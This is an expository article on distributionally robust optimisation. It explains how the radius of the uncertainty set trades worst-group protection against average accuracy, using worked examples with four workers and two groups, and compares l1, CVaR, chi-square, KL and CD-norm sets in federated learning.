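# The radius of the uncertainty set in distributionally robust optimisation: worst-case protection and its cost in average accuracy

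## What is an uncertainty set, and what does its radius control?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions or training models when the exact probability distribution of future data is unknown. It considers a set of plausible distributions and looks for the decision whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest, whereas ordinary methods aim for the best average result under one assumed distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between the older fields of stochastic programming, which works with a single known distribution, and robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set.

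The uncertainty set, which many papers call the ambiguity set, is a collection of distributions. It usually surrounds a best guess at the true distribution, and its radius sets how far from that guess the distributions may lie. Choosing a small radius means trusting the guess, while choosing a large one means preparing for data that look quite different, such as data in which a rare kind of case has become common.

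### How a good average can hide a failure

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Every example counts equally, so a kind of example that makes up one percent of the data has one percent of the weight in the average. A model can fail almost completely on that kind of example without raising its average loss much.

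Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. After ordinary training, a standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the network had to sort into blond and dark hair, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, the second of which is worse than random guessing.

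Each pair of figures gives average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. A group here is a labelled subset of the data with one combination of class and attribute, such as "waterbird, land background". Somebody has to define the groups, usually based on which shortcut they suspect the model will take.

In federated learning, the data is already divided into parts by site. A server trains one shared model across many phones, hospitals or other sites, called workers (or clients), without collecting their raw data. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) imagine a service that trains mostly on expensive phones, where 70% of owners are technical users, and then deploys the model to a wider market where only 5% are, so the model fits the phones it trained on. They also point out that whether a phone takes part in training can depend on whether it is charging or has a connection,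 so the mix of training data may reflect charging habits as much as eventual use.

Workers need not correspond to groups, since one worker may hold data from several groups. When there are very many workers, Mohri and colleagues prefer to cluster them and protect the clusters. The same mathematics applies to workers and groups because it uses only a list of parts and the model's loss on each.

### The min-max objective

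Suppose the data fall into N groups or workers, and write fⱼ(w) for the average loss on part j of a model with parameters w. A weighting p = (p₁, …, p_N) assigns each part a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to one. The nominal distribution q is the weighting at the centre of the uncertainty set. Usually qⱼ is part j's share of the training data, which makes Σⱼ qⱼ fⱼ(w) the average loss that ordinary training minimises. *Distributed Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives* (Jiao, Yang and Song, 2022) also allows q to come from side information or to weight all workers equally. The choice of q matters because average accuracy means accuracy under q. With equal weights, for example, a hospital with a hundred records counts as much as one with a hundred thousand.

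The uncertainty set P(r) holds the weightings within distance r of q, and r is the radius. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set out what such a family of sets must do: contain the nominal distribution at every radius, grow as the radius grows, and shrink to the nominal distribution alone at radius zero. (There are many ways to measure the distance, and they give sets of different shapes.) Training then solves

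min over w of max over p ∈ P(r) of Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(w).

For a given model, the inner maximisation finds the weighting in the set that makes the model's average loss largest. The outer minimisation then selects the model for which that largest loss is smallest.

Consider an invented example with two candidate models and two groups, a majority with nominal weight 0.9 and a minority with nominal weight 0.1. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on the majority and 0.80 on the minority, while Model B has losses of 0.20 and 0.30. With two groups, the uncertainty set is a range for the minority's weight, with an upper end of 0.1 + r, where r is the radius. The worst-case loss is then 0.17 + 0.7r for A and 0.21 + 0.1r for B.

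| Radius r | Largest minority weight | Worst-case loss of A | Worst-case loss of B | Training picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.170 | 0.210 | A |
| 0.05 | 15% | 0.205 | 0.215 | A |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.240 | 0.220 | B |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.300 | B |

The choice between A and B changes only at a radius of about 0.067, where the minority's weight reaches one sixth. A real class of models offers many compromises between A and B, so the shift can be more gradual.

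This objective accounts for uncertainty about the mix of groups but treats the data within each group as fixed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, consider this a gap, because a small sample represents a worker's distribution poorly. Their uncertainty set adds a ball around each worker's data, with its own radius, that allows the data points themselves to move.

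### The two ends of the scale

At radius zero the set contains only q. The inner maximisation has nothing to choose from, and DRO is ordinary training.

At the other end, P(r) takes in every possible weighting. This largest set is the full simplex. A weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, and it equals that number when all the weight sits there. So the worst weighting puts everything on the part with the highest loss, and the objective becomes

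min over w of max over j of fⱼ(w).

Training now minimises the loss of the worst group or worker. The nominal distribution no longer appears in the formula, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as a group with more than a thousand images.

Machine-learning papers generally reserve the name "group DRO" for this end of the scale. Sagawa and colleagues use the name this way, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives the same formula. This formula has no radius to tune, so an experiment that compares group DRO with ordinary training compares only the two ends of the scale and doesn't show what happens between them.

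Mohri and colleagues use a small example to prove that ordinary training and training for the worst-off worker can give different results even with unlimited data. Two workers hold the same single input. The correct label is always 1 for the first worker, and 0 or 1 with equal chance for the second. Because the input doesn't identify the worker, the model must assign the same probability to label 1 for both. Ordinary training with equal weights sets this probability to 3/4. The cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label) is then about 0.29 for the first worker and 0.84 for the second. Training for the worst-off worker sets the probability to 1/2, which makes both losses 0.69. This lowers the second worker's loss by about 0.14 but raises the first's by 0.41, so the average loss rises from 0.56 to 0.69. The difference comes from the conflict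 between the workers' distributions, not from errors in estimating them.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that DRO becomes stochastic optimisation when the set contains only the true distribution. When the set contains all distributions on the possible outcomes, DRO becomes robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome. The full simplex over groups gives much weaker protection than robust optimisation, because it protects the worst group's average and individual examples in that group can still do badly.

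### Why the worst case rises and the model need not get worse

For a fixed model, the worst-case loss never falls as the radius grows, because every weighting allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one, and adding candidates cannot lower a maximum. Gotoh and colleagues write the worst-case loss as the nominal average plus an "ambiguity cost", which is zero at radius zero and never decreases as the radius grows. Both columns of losses in the table follow this pattern.

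Model A has the same loss on each group at radius 0.90 as at radius zero. Only the weighting used to score it has become harsher, so the change doesn't mean the model has got worse. Training, however, can choose a different model as the radius changes. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the general case with two rising curves that cross, one for each decision. One starts lower but climbs steeply, and the other starts higher but climbs slowly. Beyond the radius where they cross, the decision with the flatter curve is the better choice.

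Even the best achievable worst-case loss rises with the radius, from 0.170 to 0.205, 0.220 and 0.300 in the table. Over the same range, training moves from A to B, which lowers the minority's actual loss from 0.80 to 0.30 and raises the average loss under the nominal weights from 0.17 to 0.21. The objective's value is therefore a poor guide to whether a larger radius has helped. It is more useful to compare the two trained models' losses under the nominal weights and on the worst group.

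### The penalty form

Some methods have no hard limit on distance. They let p range over the full simplex and charge for straying from q:

min over w of max over p of [ Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(w) − λ D(p, q) ],

where D measures distance and λ is the size of the penalty. **This parameter runs the opposite way from a radius.** A very large λ makes any departure from q too expensive, which gives ordinary training, and λ = 0 gives training for the worst group. Papers write the radius as ε, ρ, β or Γ, and a Greek letter alone does not settle which kind of parameter it is. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check whether "larger" means more robust or less.

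Federated methods use both penalties and constraints. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (2021) starts with the plain min-max problem over users' weights, then extends its algorithm to objectives with a penalty (a regulariser) on the weights. Jiao and colleagues prefer a constraint, which guarantees that every weighting considered lies within stated bounds. They argue that it also makes better use of the prior weighting.

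Liu and colleagues show that, for any fixed model, a worst-case distribution under their penalty is also a worst-case distribution within a ball of some "induced" radius. That radius depends on the model, so a fixed penalty does not correspond to a fixed radius. In the two-model example, suppose the penalty for raising the minority's weight by r is λr². For model A, the most damaging shift maximises 0.7r − λr², which gives r = 0.35/λ. For model B, it is 0.05/λ. At λ = 1, the same penalty therefore acts like a radius of 0.35 on A and 0.05 on B. As training evens out the losses, shifting weight raises the average loss by less, so the effective radius shrinks.

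### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule into statistical decision theory in work published between 1939 and 1950. According to the University of St Andrews biography of Wald, opinions differed on how much this owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald's maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* illustrates it with a table of three options and five scenarios. One option has payoffs of 5, 4, 4, 6 and 9, and another has payoffs of 8, 8, 3, 7 and 5. The first ranks higher under the rule because its worst payoff is 4 rather than 3, although its simple average is 5.6 rather than 6.2. The difference in averages is a small example of what is now called the price of robustness, the average performance given up for protection against the worst case.

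Herbert Scarf applied worst-case reasoning to distributions in 1958, asking how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A. L. Soyster's 1973 paper proposed robust optimisation, which used a set of parameter values and no probabilities. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the idea was then neglected until the late 1990s, and one complaint was that it was too cautious. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim addressed that complaint in *The Price of Robustness* (2004) with a single "budget" parameter, Γ, which caps how many uncertain coefficients may take their worst values at once. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, a full budget gives Soyster's, and the user can choose any value in between.

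The name "distributionally robust optimisation" caught on after a 2010 paper by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye. Early uncertainty sets fixed moments such as the mean and variance, so no setting could shrink them to a single distribution. Kuhn and colleagues credit two groups, led by Aharon Ben-Tal (2013) and Zizhuo Wang (2016), with introducing sets that contain every distribution near a reference distribution. The radius, in the sense used here, came with those sets. Jiao and colleagues later combined the two approaches in an uncertainty set for federated training. Their set centres on a prior weighting of the workers, and a budget Γ limits how far the weights may move from it.

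## How does a larger radius move weight onto the worst groups or workers?

For a fixed model, each worker's loss fⱼ is a constant, so the inner maximisation is only over the N weights pⱼ. Its objective, Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ, is linear in those weights, so moving weight from one worker to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between their losses. The worst weighting therefore shifts weight from workers with low losses to workers with high losses, as far as the uncertainty set permits.

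Each training step uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the workers' gradients. A worker's gradient measures how its loss responds to small changes in the parameters. Doubling a worker's weight doubles its influence on the step.

The example in this section has four workers, each with a nominal weight of 0.25. Workers 1 to 4 have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, so the mean loss is 0.6 and the variance is 0.14.

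### Total variation

The l1 set limits the total change in the weights:

Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ| ≤ r.

When one worker gains weight, others must lose the same amount, so the sum of absolute changes in weight counts each move twice, and a radius of r lets at most r/2 move between workers. Gotoh and colleagues use this sum as the radius, while Kuhn and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum. A radius of 0.2 in the first paper therefore describes the same set as 0.1 in the second.

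The weighted average loss rises most when weight moves from the worker with the lowest loss to the worker with the highest. Gotoh and colleagues prove that when the radius is below the smallest nominal weight, this single transfer is a worst case, and the other workers' weights don't change. With a radius of 0.2, a weight of 0.1 moves from Worker 1 to Worker 4. The weights become 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, and the worst-case loss is 0.6 + 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.70.

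At a radius of 0.5, Worker 1 has no weight left and the worst-case loss is 0.85. Increasing the radius further moves weight from Worker 2, which reaches zero weight at a radius of 1.0 and a loss of 1.05, and then from Worker 3. At a radius of 1.5, Worker 4 has all the weight and the loss is 1.2. Each stage raises the loss by less than the one before, because the weight comes from workers with higher losses.

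Kuhn and colleagues derive a formula that covers every stage. If s is the amount of weight that moves, the worst-case loss is

s × (highest loss) + (1 − s) × (mean loss over the worst 1 − s of the nominal weight).

In the example, s is 0.1. The worst 90% of the nominal weight excludes part of Worker 1's weight and has a mean loss of about 0.644, so the formula again gives 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.644 = 0.70.

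### Capped ratios and CVaR

A mean over the worst part of a distribution is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or the superquantile. It also solves the inner problem for another common set, which limits how many times its nominal weight a worker may receive:

0 ≤ pⱼ ≤ (1 + r) qⱼ, with the weights adding up to one.

Gotoh and colleagues call this the budgeted set. "Capped-ratio set" is a safer name, since other papers use "budget" for the parameter Γ.

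A greedy rule finds the worst weights. It goes through the workers from highest loss to lowest, giving each one its full cap until the total reaches one. The last worker to receive any weight gets the remainder, and those after it get zero. With r = 1, the cap is twice the nominal weight, or 0.5 per worker. Workers 4 and 3 get 0.5 each, Workers 1 and 2 get zero, and the worst-case loss is (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.90.

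This is the mean loss of the worst half of the workers. In general, the worst-case loss equals CVaR at the fraction θ = 1/(1 + r), meaning the mean loss over the worst θ of the nominal weight. An equivalent definition is

CVaR = min over γ of [ γ + (1/θ) Σⱼ qⱼ max(fⱼ − γ, 0) ],

which replaces the search over N weights with a search for one threshold γ. In the example, γ = 0.6 gives 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. Papers disagree about the label. Gotoh and colleagues index CVaR by the share of the distribution that it leaves out, and Kuhn and colleagues by the share that it keeps, so a 95% CVaR in one paper is a 5% CVaR in the other.

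*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) applies this set to federated training with equal nominal weights, so none of the n workers can have a weight above 1/(θn). A larger θ means less robustness. At θ = 1 the objective is the plain average, and as θ approaches zero it becomes the loss of the worst worker. With four workers, this happens at θ = 0.25.

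In each round of their algorithm, the server samples some workers, estimates the loss that separates the worst fraction θ from the rest, and averages only the updates from workers at or above that threshold, so it needs no explicit weights. The workers report their losses through a noisy, encrypted histogram, which hides individual values from the server. Filtering by this threshold gives the exact worst-case weights when θ times the number of sampled workers is a whole number and no losses tie, and otherwise approximates them. At θ = 0.4 in the four-worker example, the exact weights are 0.625 on Worker 4 and 0.375 on Worker 3, for a loss of 0.975, whereas filtering weights the two equally and gives 0.90.

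Sampling adds another discrepancy, because the expected CVaR of a random sample differs from the CVaR of the population. Suppose the server draws two of the four workers and keeps the one with the higher loss (θ = 0.5). The higher loss averages about 0.87 over the six possible pairs, compared with a CVaR of 0.90 for all four workers. Pillutla and colleagues therefore analyse training on the expected CVaR of a sample. Their bound on the difference from the true objective is proportional to 1/√(θm), where m is the number of sampled workers, so a smaller θ requires a larger sample to keep the same bound.

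The capped-ratio set can remove the best workers from training. Gotoh and colleagues also study a set that prevents this by mixing the nominal weights with the capped ones. Its radius is the share of the mixture that goes to the capped weights, and its worst-case loss is the same mixture of the mean and CVaR. With a radius of 0.5 and a cap of twice nominal, the weights are 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375, and the worst-case loss is 0.75. At the largest radius, 1, the worst-case loss is 0.90, and the designer can increase it further only by raising the cap.

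### Smooth divergences: chi-square and KL

Divergence sets measure the change in each worker's weight relative to its nominal weight, using a function φ that is zero when the two are equal:

Σⱼ qⱼ φ(pⱼ/qⱼ) ≤ r.

Gotoh and colleagues call φ smooth if it is strictly convex and twice differentiable, with its minimum at 1 and positive curvature there. Small changes in weight then add very little to the divergence and large ones add much more, so the worst case spreads its changes over all the workers. The weights take the form pⱼ = qⱼ h(δ(fⱼ + c)), where h is the inverse of φ's derivative. The constants δ and c make the weights add up to one and use the whole radius.

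For the modified chi-square divergence, φ(z) = (z − 1)²/2, h is a straight line and the weights are

pⱼ = qⱼ [ 1 + √(2r/V) × (fⱼ − mean) ],

where V is the variance of the losses under the nominal weights. A worker gains weight if its loss is above the mean and loses weight if it is below, in proportion to the distance from the mean. At a radius of 0.02, the square root is about 0.535 and the weights are about 0.197, 0.223, 0.250 and 0.330. The worst-case loss is about 0.675.

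The formula holds until a weight reaches zero. In the example, Worker 1's weight reaches zero at a radius of 0.4375, where the other weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625 and the loss is 0.95. At larger radii, Worker 1's weight stays at zero, and the solver has to recompute the constants for the remaining workers.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(z) = z log z − z + 1, which turns the constraint into Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) ≤ r. The worst weights are then exponential in the loss: pⱼ is proportional to qⱼ exp(fⱼ/λ). Kuhn and colleagues reduce the whole problem to a search over one variable:

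worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + λ log Σⱼ qⱼ exp(fⱼ/λ) ].

A smaller λ concentrates the weight more. At a radius of 0.02, the search ends at λ ≈ 1.94, with weights of about 0.200, 0.221, 0.245 and 0.334 and a worst-case loss of 0.676. The result is almost the same as for chi-square. Fixing λ in advance instead of searching for it gives the penalty form.

The two sets differ more at large radii. KL weights fall towards zero but stay positive, so every worker keeps some influence on training until all the weight is on the worst one.

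### The CD-norm set

Jiao and colleagues call their set for federated training the constrained D-norm (CD-norm) set. It adds to Bertsimas and Sim's budgeted set, the D-norm set, the requirement that the weights form a probability distribution. Each worker j has a bound p̃ⱼ on how far its weight may move, and Γ limits the sum of the moves as fractions of those bounds:

−p̃ⱼ ≤ pⱼ − qⱼ ≤ p̃ⱼ for every j, and Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|/p̃ⱼ ≤ Γ.

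Γ acts as the radius. Because no fraction can exceed one, the sum can never exceed N, and raising Γ beyond N changes nothing.

Suppose every bound in the example is 0.1. At Γ = 2, two workers' weights can change by the full 0.1, so 0.1 passes from Worker 1 to Worker 4 and the loss is 0.70, the same as in the l1 set at radius 0.2. At Γ = 4, Workers 3 and 4 each gain 0.1 and Workers 1 and 2 each lose 0.1. The weights are then 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, and the loss is 0.72. The l1 set with the same total movement would put 0.45 on Worker 4 and reach a loss of 0.80. The second half of the budget raises the loss by much less than the first because Worker 4 is already at its bound, so the extra weight can only go to Worker 3.

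With equal bounds, a computer can find these weights by sorting the losses and pairing workers from the two ends of the list. It then moves weight from the better worker in each pair to the worse one until the budget runs out. Sorting takes most of the time, and its running time grows as O(N log N), only slightly faster than the number of workers. If N is odd, the middle worker has no partner, so increasing Γ beyond N − 1 has no further effect.

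Jiao and colleagues propose to sort the products p̃ⱼfⱼ, but this rule is safe only when the bounds are equal. Adding a constant to every loss can change the order of these products, even though it does not change which weighting is worst. In general, the solver should rank workers by p̃ⱼ|fⱼ − μ|, where μ is the loss level at which the weight gained matches the weight lost. Finding μ requires an additional search.

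At regular intervals during the early part of training, the server computes the worst weighting for the current losses and stores it if it is more damaging than every weighting already stored. It also discards stored weightings that no longer affect the solution.

### What the same radius means in different sets

The table compares the uncertainty sets on the four workers. In the third and fourth columns, the radii are adjusted so that every set has a worst-case loss of 0.70, which separates the effect of shape from that of size.

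| Set | Loss at radius 0.2 | Radius for a loss of 0.70 | Weights of Workers 1–4 at that radius | Radius where growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.150, 0.250, 0.250, 0.350 | 1.5 |
| Capped ratio | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.063, 0.313, 0.313, 0.313 | 3 |
| Chi-square | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.179, 0.214, 0.250, 0.357 | 1.5 |
| KL | 0.85 | 0.034 | 0.185, 0.212, 0.242, 0.361 | 1.39 |
| CD-norm, bounds of 0.1 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.150, 0.250, 0.250, 0.350 | 4 |

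A radius of 0.2 gives worst-case losses from 0.61 to 0.85 depending on how the uncertainty set is defined, so a radius is hard to interpret without that definition. A value that one paper recommends for a KL radius does not carry over directly to an l1 radius.

The sets assign different weights even where the losses agree. Worker 2 does better than average, yet the capped-ratio set raises its weight from 0.25 to 0.313. When the cap is low, the set can redistribute the weight Worker 1 loses only by raising every other worker's weight by the same proportion. The l1 set leaves Worker 2's weight unchanged, and the smooth divergences reduce it. A capped-ratio set with a small radius is therefore a poor choice for a designer who wants training to concentrate on the worst worker. With a large radius, the same set concentrates weight on the worst workers and gives the rest none.

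Unequal nominal weights widen these differences. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images. If this group has the highest loss, an l1 radius of 0.2 raises its weight to about 11%, while a cap of twice nominal allows only 2.3%. Putting all the weight on the group would take an l1 radius of about 1.98, a KL radius of 4.45, a chi-square radius of 42 or a cap of nearly 86 times nominal. **Sets that limit ratios protect a small group much less than sets that limit the absolute change in weight.** A worker with a nominal weight of zero can gain weight in an l1 set but never in a KL or capped-ratio set, however badly the model does on it.

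Every set also has a radius beyond which a further increase changes nothing. For the l1, capped-ratio, chi-square and KL sets, this happens when all the weight is on the worst worker and the loss equals the full-simplex value of 1.2. The CD-norm set in the example stops at 0.72 because the bounds of 0.1 still hold. An experimenter who raises Γ and sees no further effect may therefore have reached the limit set by the bounds rather than the most protection possible. If all workers have the same loss, the radius doesn't affect the worst-case loss in any of the sets, because moving weight between equal losses leaves the total unchanged.

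### Parameters and computing cost

Jiao, Yang and Song (2023), in *Federated Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives*, compare six uncertainty sets by how many parameters control robustness and how much computation it takes to find the worst-case weights. The table gives their parameter counts and shows how their bounds on computation grow with the number of workers N, omitting factors that depend on numerical precision. The last column lists choices that the parameter counts leave out.

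| Set | Parameters counted | Growth of cost with N | Choices not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box: lower and upper limits on each weight | 2N | N log N | None |
| Ellipsoid around the nominal weights | 1 | N³ | The matrix that sets its shape |
| Polyhedron with L linear limits | L(N + 1) | (L + N)^1.5 × N² | None |
| KL divergence | 1 | N^3.5 | None |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 1 | N⁷ | Distances between workers |
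| CD-norm | 1 | N log N | N bounds |

Doubling the number of workers multiplies N log N by slightly more than two, N³ by eight and N⁷ by 128. On these figures, only the CD-norm set has a single parameter and requires little computation. Jiao and colleagues recommend it and the box for servers with limited computing power.

The comparison favours the CD-norm set in two ways. First, it counts the limits of the box but not the bounds of the CD-norm set, which the designer must also choose. Giving all workers the same bound reduces the choice to two numbers, but then the set no longer reflects what the designer knows about individual workers. Second, the comparison leaves out boxes that are just as simple, such as the capped-ratio set. Its lower limits are zero and its upper limits are all the same multiple of the nominal weights, so it needs only one parameter and one sort.

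The complexity bounds for KL and the ellipsoid also assume a general-purpose solver. The one-variable search of Kuhn and colleagues computes only N exponentials at each step, so its running time grows in proportion to N times the number of steps. The chi-square set is an ellipsoid with a particular matrix, and its weights follow directly from the mean and variance until a weight reaches zero. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer the CD-norm to these sets, and a better reason is that it limits each worker's weight separately.

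The Wasserstein-1 set limits the amount of weight moved multiplied by the distance it moves between workers, which makes sense if some workers resemble each other more than others. Jiao and colleagues number the workers and define distance as the difference between their numbers. In the example, a radius of 0.1 then moves 0.1 from Worker 3 to its neighbour, Worker 4, and gives a loss of 0.66. If Workers 1 and 3 swapped numbers, the same radius would move the weight from the worker with the lowest loss and give 0.70. Before using this set, a designer needs a measure of distance that reflects how similar the workers' data are.

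## What does a larger radius cost on average, in theory?

A larger radius raises two losses, and writers on DRO call both increases its cost. One is the guaranteed loss, the smallest worst-case loss that any model can achieve over the uncertainty set. The other is the trained model's average loss under the nominal distribution. Only the increase in average loss measures what a user gives up if the data never shift.

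The chosen model's average loss is never lower than at radius zero, because radius zero is ordinary training, which minimises average loss. It is also never higher than the guaranteed loss, because the guaranteed loss is the worst case over a set that contains the nominal distribution. Within these limits, the average loss and the guaranteed loss can behave very differently.

### An example with two groups

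Suppose a model has one parameter, w. Group A makes up 90% of the data and has a loss of w², which is lowest at w = 0. Group B makes up the other 10% and has a loss of (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The uncertainty set allows up to r of the probability to move from one group to the other.

While w is below 0.5, B has the higher loss, so its worst-case weight is 0.1 + r. For any weight b on B, the weighted loss (1 − b)w² + b(w − 1)² is smallest at w = b. Training therefore gives w = 0.1 + r until r reaches 0.4. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25, and moving weight between them doesn't change the weighted loss. A higher w would give A the higher loss, so w stays at 0.5 for every larger radius.

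Up to r = 0.4, the results are:

- average loss = 0.09 + r²
- B's loss = (0.9 − r)²
- guaranteed loss = 0.09 + 0.8r − r²

| Radius r | Chosen w | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 and above | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

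Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.1 lowers B's loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by 0.01. Increasing it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers B's loss by only 0.11 and raises the average loss by 0.07. **Protecting B raises the average loss less at small radii than at large ones.** At radius zero the model is at the minimum of the average-loss curve, where the curve is flat, so a small move away raises the average loss very little. B's loss falls quickly because it is on a steep part of its curve.

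The guaranteed loss follows the opposite pattern, rising by 0.07 over the first 0.1 of radius and by 0.01 over the last 0.1. At r ≈ 0.117, it has completed half of its total rise, while the average loss has completed about 9% of its own.

The guaranteed loss has this shape whenever the distance that defines the set is convex. Gotoh and colleagues point out that, for a fixed decision, the worst-case loss is then a concave function of the radius, meaning that each equal increase in the radius adds no more to the loss than the one before. Taking the minimum over decisions preserves concavity, so the guaranteed loss is concave too.

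Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, prove a version of this for an objective that mixes the average loss with a worst-case loss. They conclude that "conservatism" grows fastest when the weight on the worst case is small. They use the word for the guaranteed value, but acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition and that other papers use it for the size of the set. Reading it as the average performance given up would lead to the wrong conclusion from the table above.

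The guaranteed loss also levels off in more complicated problems. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* includes a test on graph k-median, the problem of choosing k central points in a network. The optimal value rose with the radius until it reached the value of the fully robust problem, close to the threshold that the theory predicts, and stayed there at every larger radius tested.

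### The price of robustness and the price of ambiguity

*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) measures the price of robustness as the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario. In the two-group example, this is an increase of r² in the average loss, or 11% of the original average loss at r = 0.1.

Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, define the "price of ambiguity" as the relative fall in the guaranteed optimal utility from its value at radius zero. They prove that this price never decreases as the radius grows, and show that the guaranteed utility falls at a rate equal to the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint, which they call the "shadow price of robustness".

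For losses, the price of ambiguity is the relative rise in the guaranteed loss. In the two-group example, it is 78% at r = 0.1, seven times the price of robustness. At r = 0.4 both are 178%, because the two groups have equal losses and so the guaranteed loss equals the average loss. A high price of ambiguity at a small radius is therefore not evidence that the chosen model does badly on ordinary data.

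Hsieh and Gan's main result is a proof that modelling the noise in data, instead of treating the data as clean, lowers the price of ambiguity if the noise averages to zero. In their reformulation, the expected distance from each data point after noise has been added counts against the radius. Zero-mean noise can only lengthen that distance, so the adversary can do less damage with the same radius. This improves the guarantee but doesn't show that the chosen decision has a higher average utility.

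The experiment does show how the decision changes with the radius. The decision is how to divide transmission power in a communication network among regular, VIP and high-demand users. At a radius of 0.01 the high-demand users receive most of the power, and as the radius grows to 0.1 the division becomes more equal.

### Average loss plus a charge for spread

Gotoh and colleagues derive a general formula for the trade-off. Let V(ε, x) be the worst-case expected loss of decision x at radius ε. They define the decision's worst-case sensitivity S(x) as the rate at which this loss rises as the radius grows from zero:

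S(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [V(ε, x) − average loss of x] / g(ε).

The function g(ε) puts the radius on a scale that makes the limit finite. Rearranging the definition gives V(ε, x) = average loss + g(ε) S(x), plus terms that are much smaller than g(ε) when the radius is small. DRO looks for the decision with the smallest V, so it approximately solves

min over x of [ average loss of x + g(ε) × S(x) ].

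**For a small radius, DRO is ordinary training plus a penalty on sensitivity, and the radius sets the penalty's weight.** In the two-group example, sensitivity is the gap between the groups' losses, (w − 1)² − w² = 1 − 2w. The penalised loss is therefore 0.09 + (w − 0.1)² + r(1 − 2w), which is smallest at w = 0.1 + r. This is the exact solution, and at w = 0.5 the gap is zero, so the penalty is zero too.

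The uncertainty set determines both g and S. The last column below gives the sensitivity for the earlier example of four equally weighted workers with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2.

| Set | g(ε) | Worst-case sensitivity | Four workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | ε | Half the gap between the highest and lowest loss | 0.50 |
| Capped ratio | ε | Mean loss minus lowest loss | 0.40 |
| Smooth divergences, such as chi-square and KL | √ε | √(2 × variance of the losses / φ″(1)) | 0.53 |
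| Nominal weights mixed with capped weights | ε | CVaR minus mean loss | 0.30, with a cap of twice nominal |
| Nominal weights mixed with the full simplex | ε | Highest loss minus mean loss | 0.60 |
| Wasserstein-1 | ε | Steepest rise in loss per unit of distance moved | 0.60, with distances from worker numbers |

These values, like the radii, cannot be compared across rows. At a radius of 0.2, the formula gives exactly the earlier worst-case losses for the l1 and capped-ratio sets and nearly the same loss for KL (0.84 instead of 0.85).

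The square root appears for smooth divergences because changing the weights by a small fraction δ produces a divergence proportional to δ², so a radius of ε allows changes proportional to √ε. With a chi-square set, the average loss in the two-group example is 0.09 + 0.18ε, which is a straight line when plotted against the radius. The models and the trade-off between group B's loss and the average loss are the same as before, but the radius is measured on a different scale. A straight line in one paper and a curve in another may therefore describe the same trade-off.

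Gotoh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-case sensitivity is a measure of spread. It is zero only when the loss is the same in every outcome, it doubles when all losses double, and it stays the same when a constant is added to all of them. A decision with widely spread losses is fragile because a small change in the probability of an extreme outcome changes its average loss a lot.

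A method that penalises spread can reduce it by improving the bad outcomes or by worsening the good ones. Both happen in the two-group model. As r rises from 0 to 0.4, the gap between the groups narrows by 0.80, of which 0.56 comes from B's improvement and 0.24 from A's decline.

### Why the radius traces a frontier

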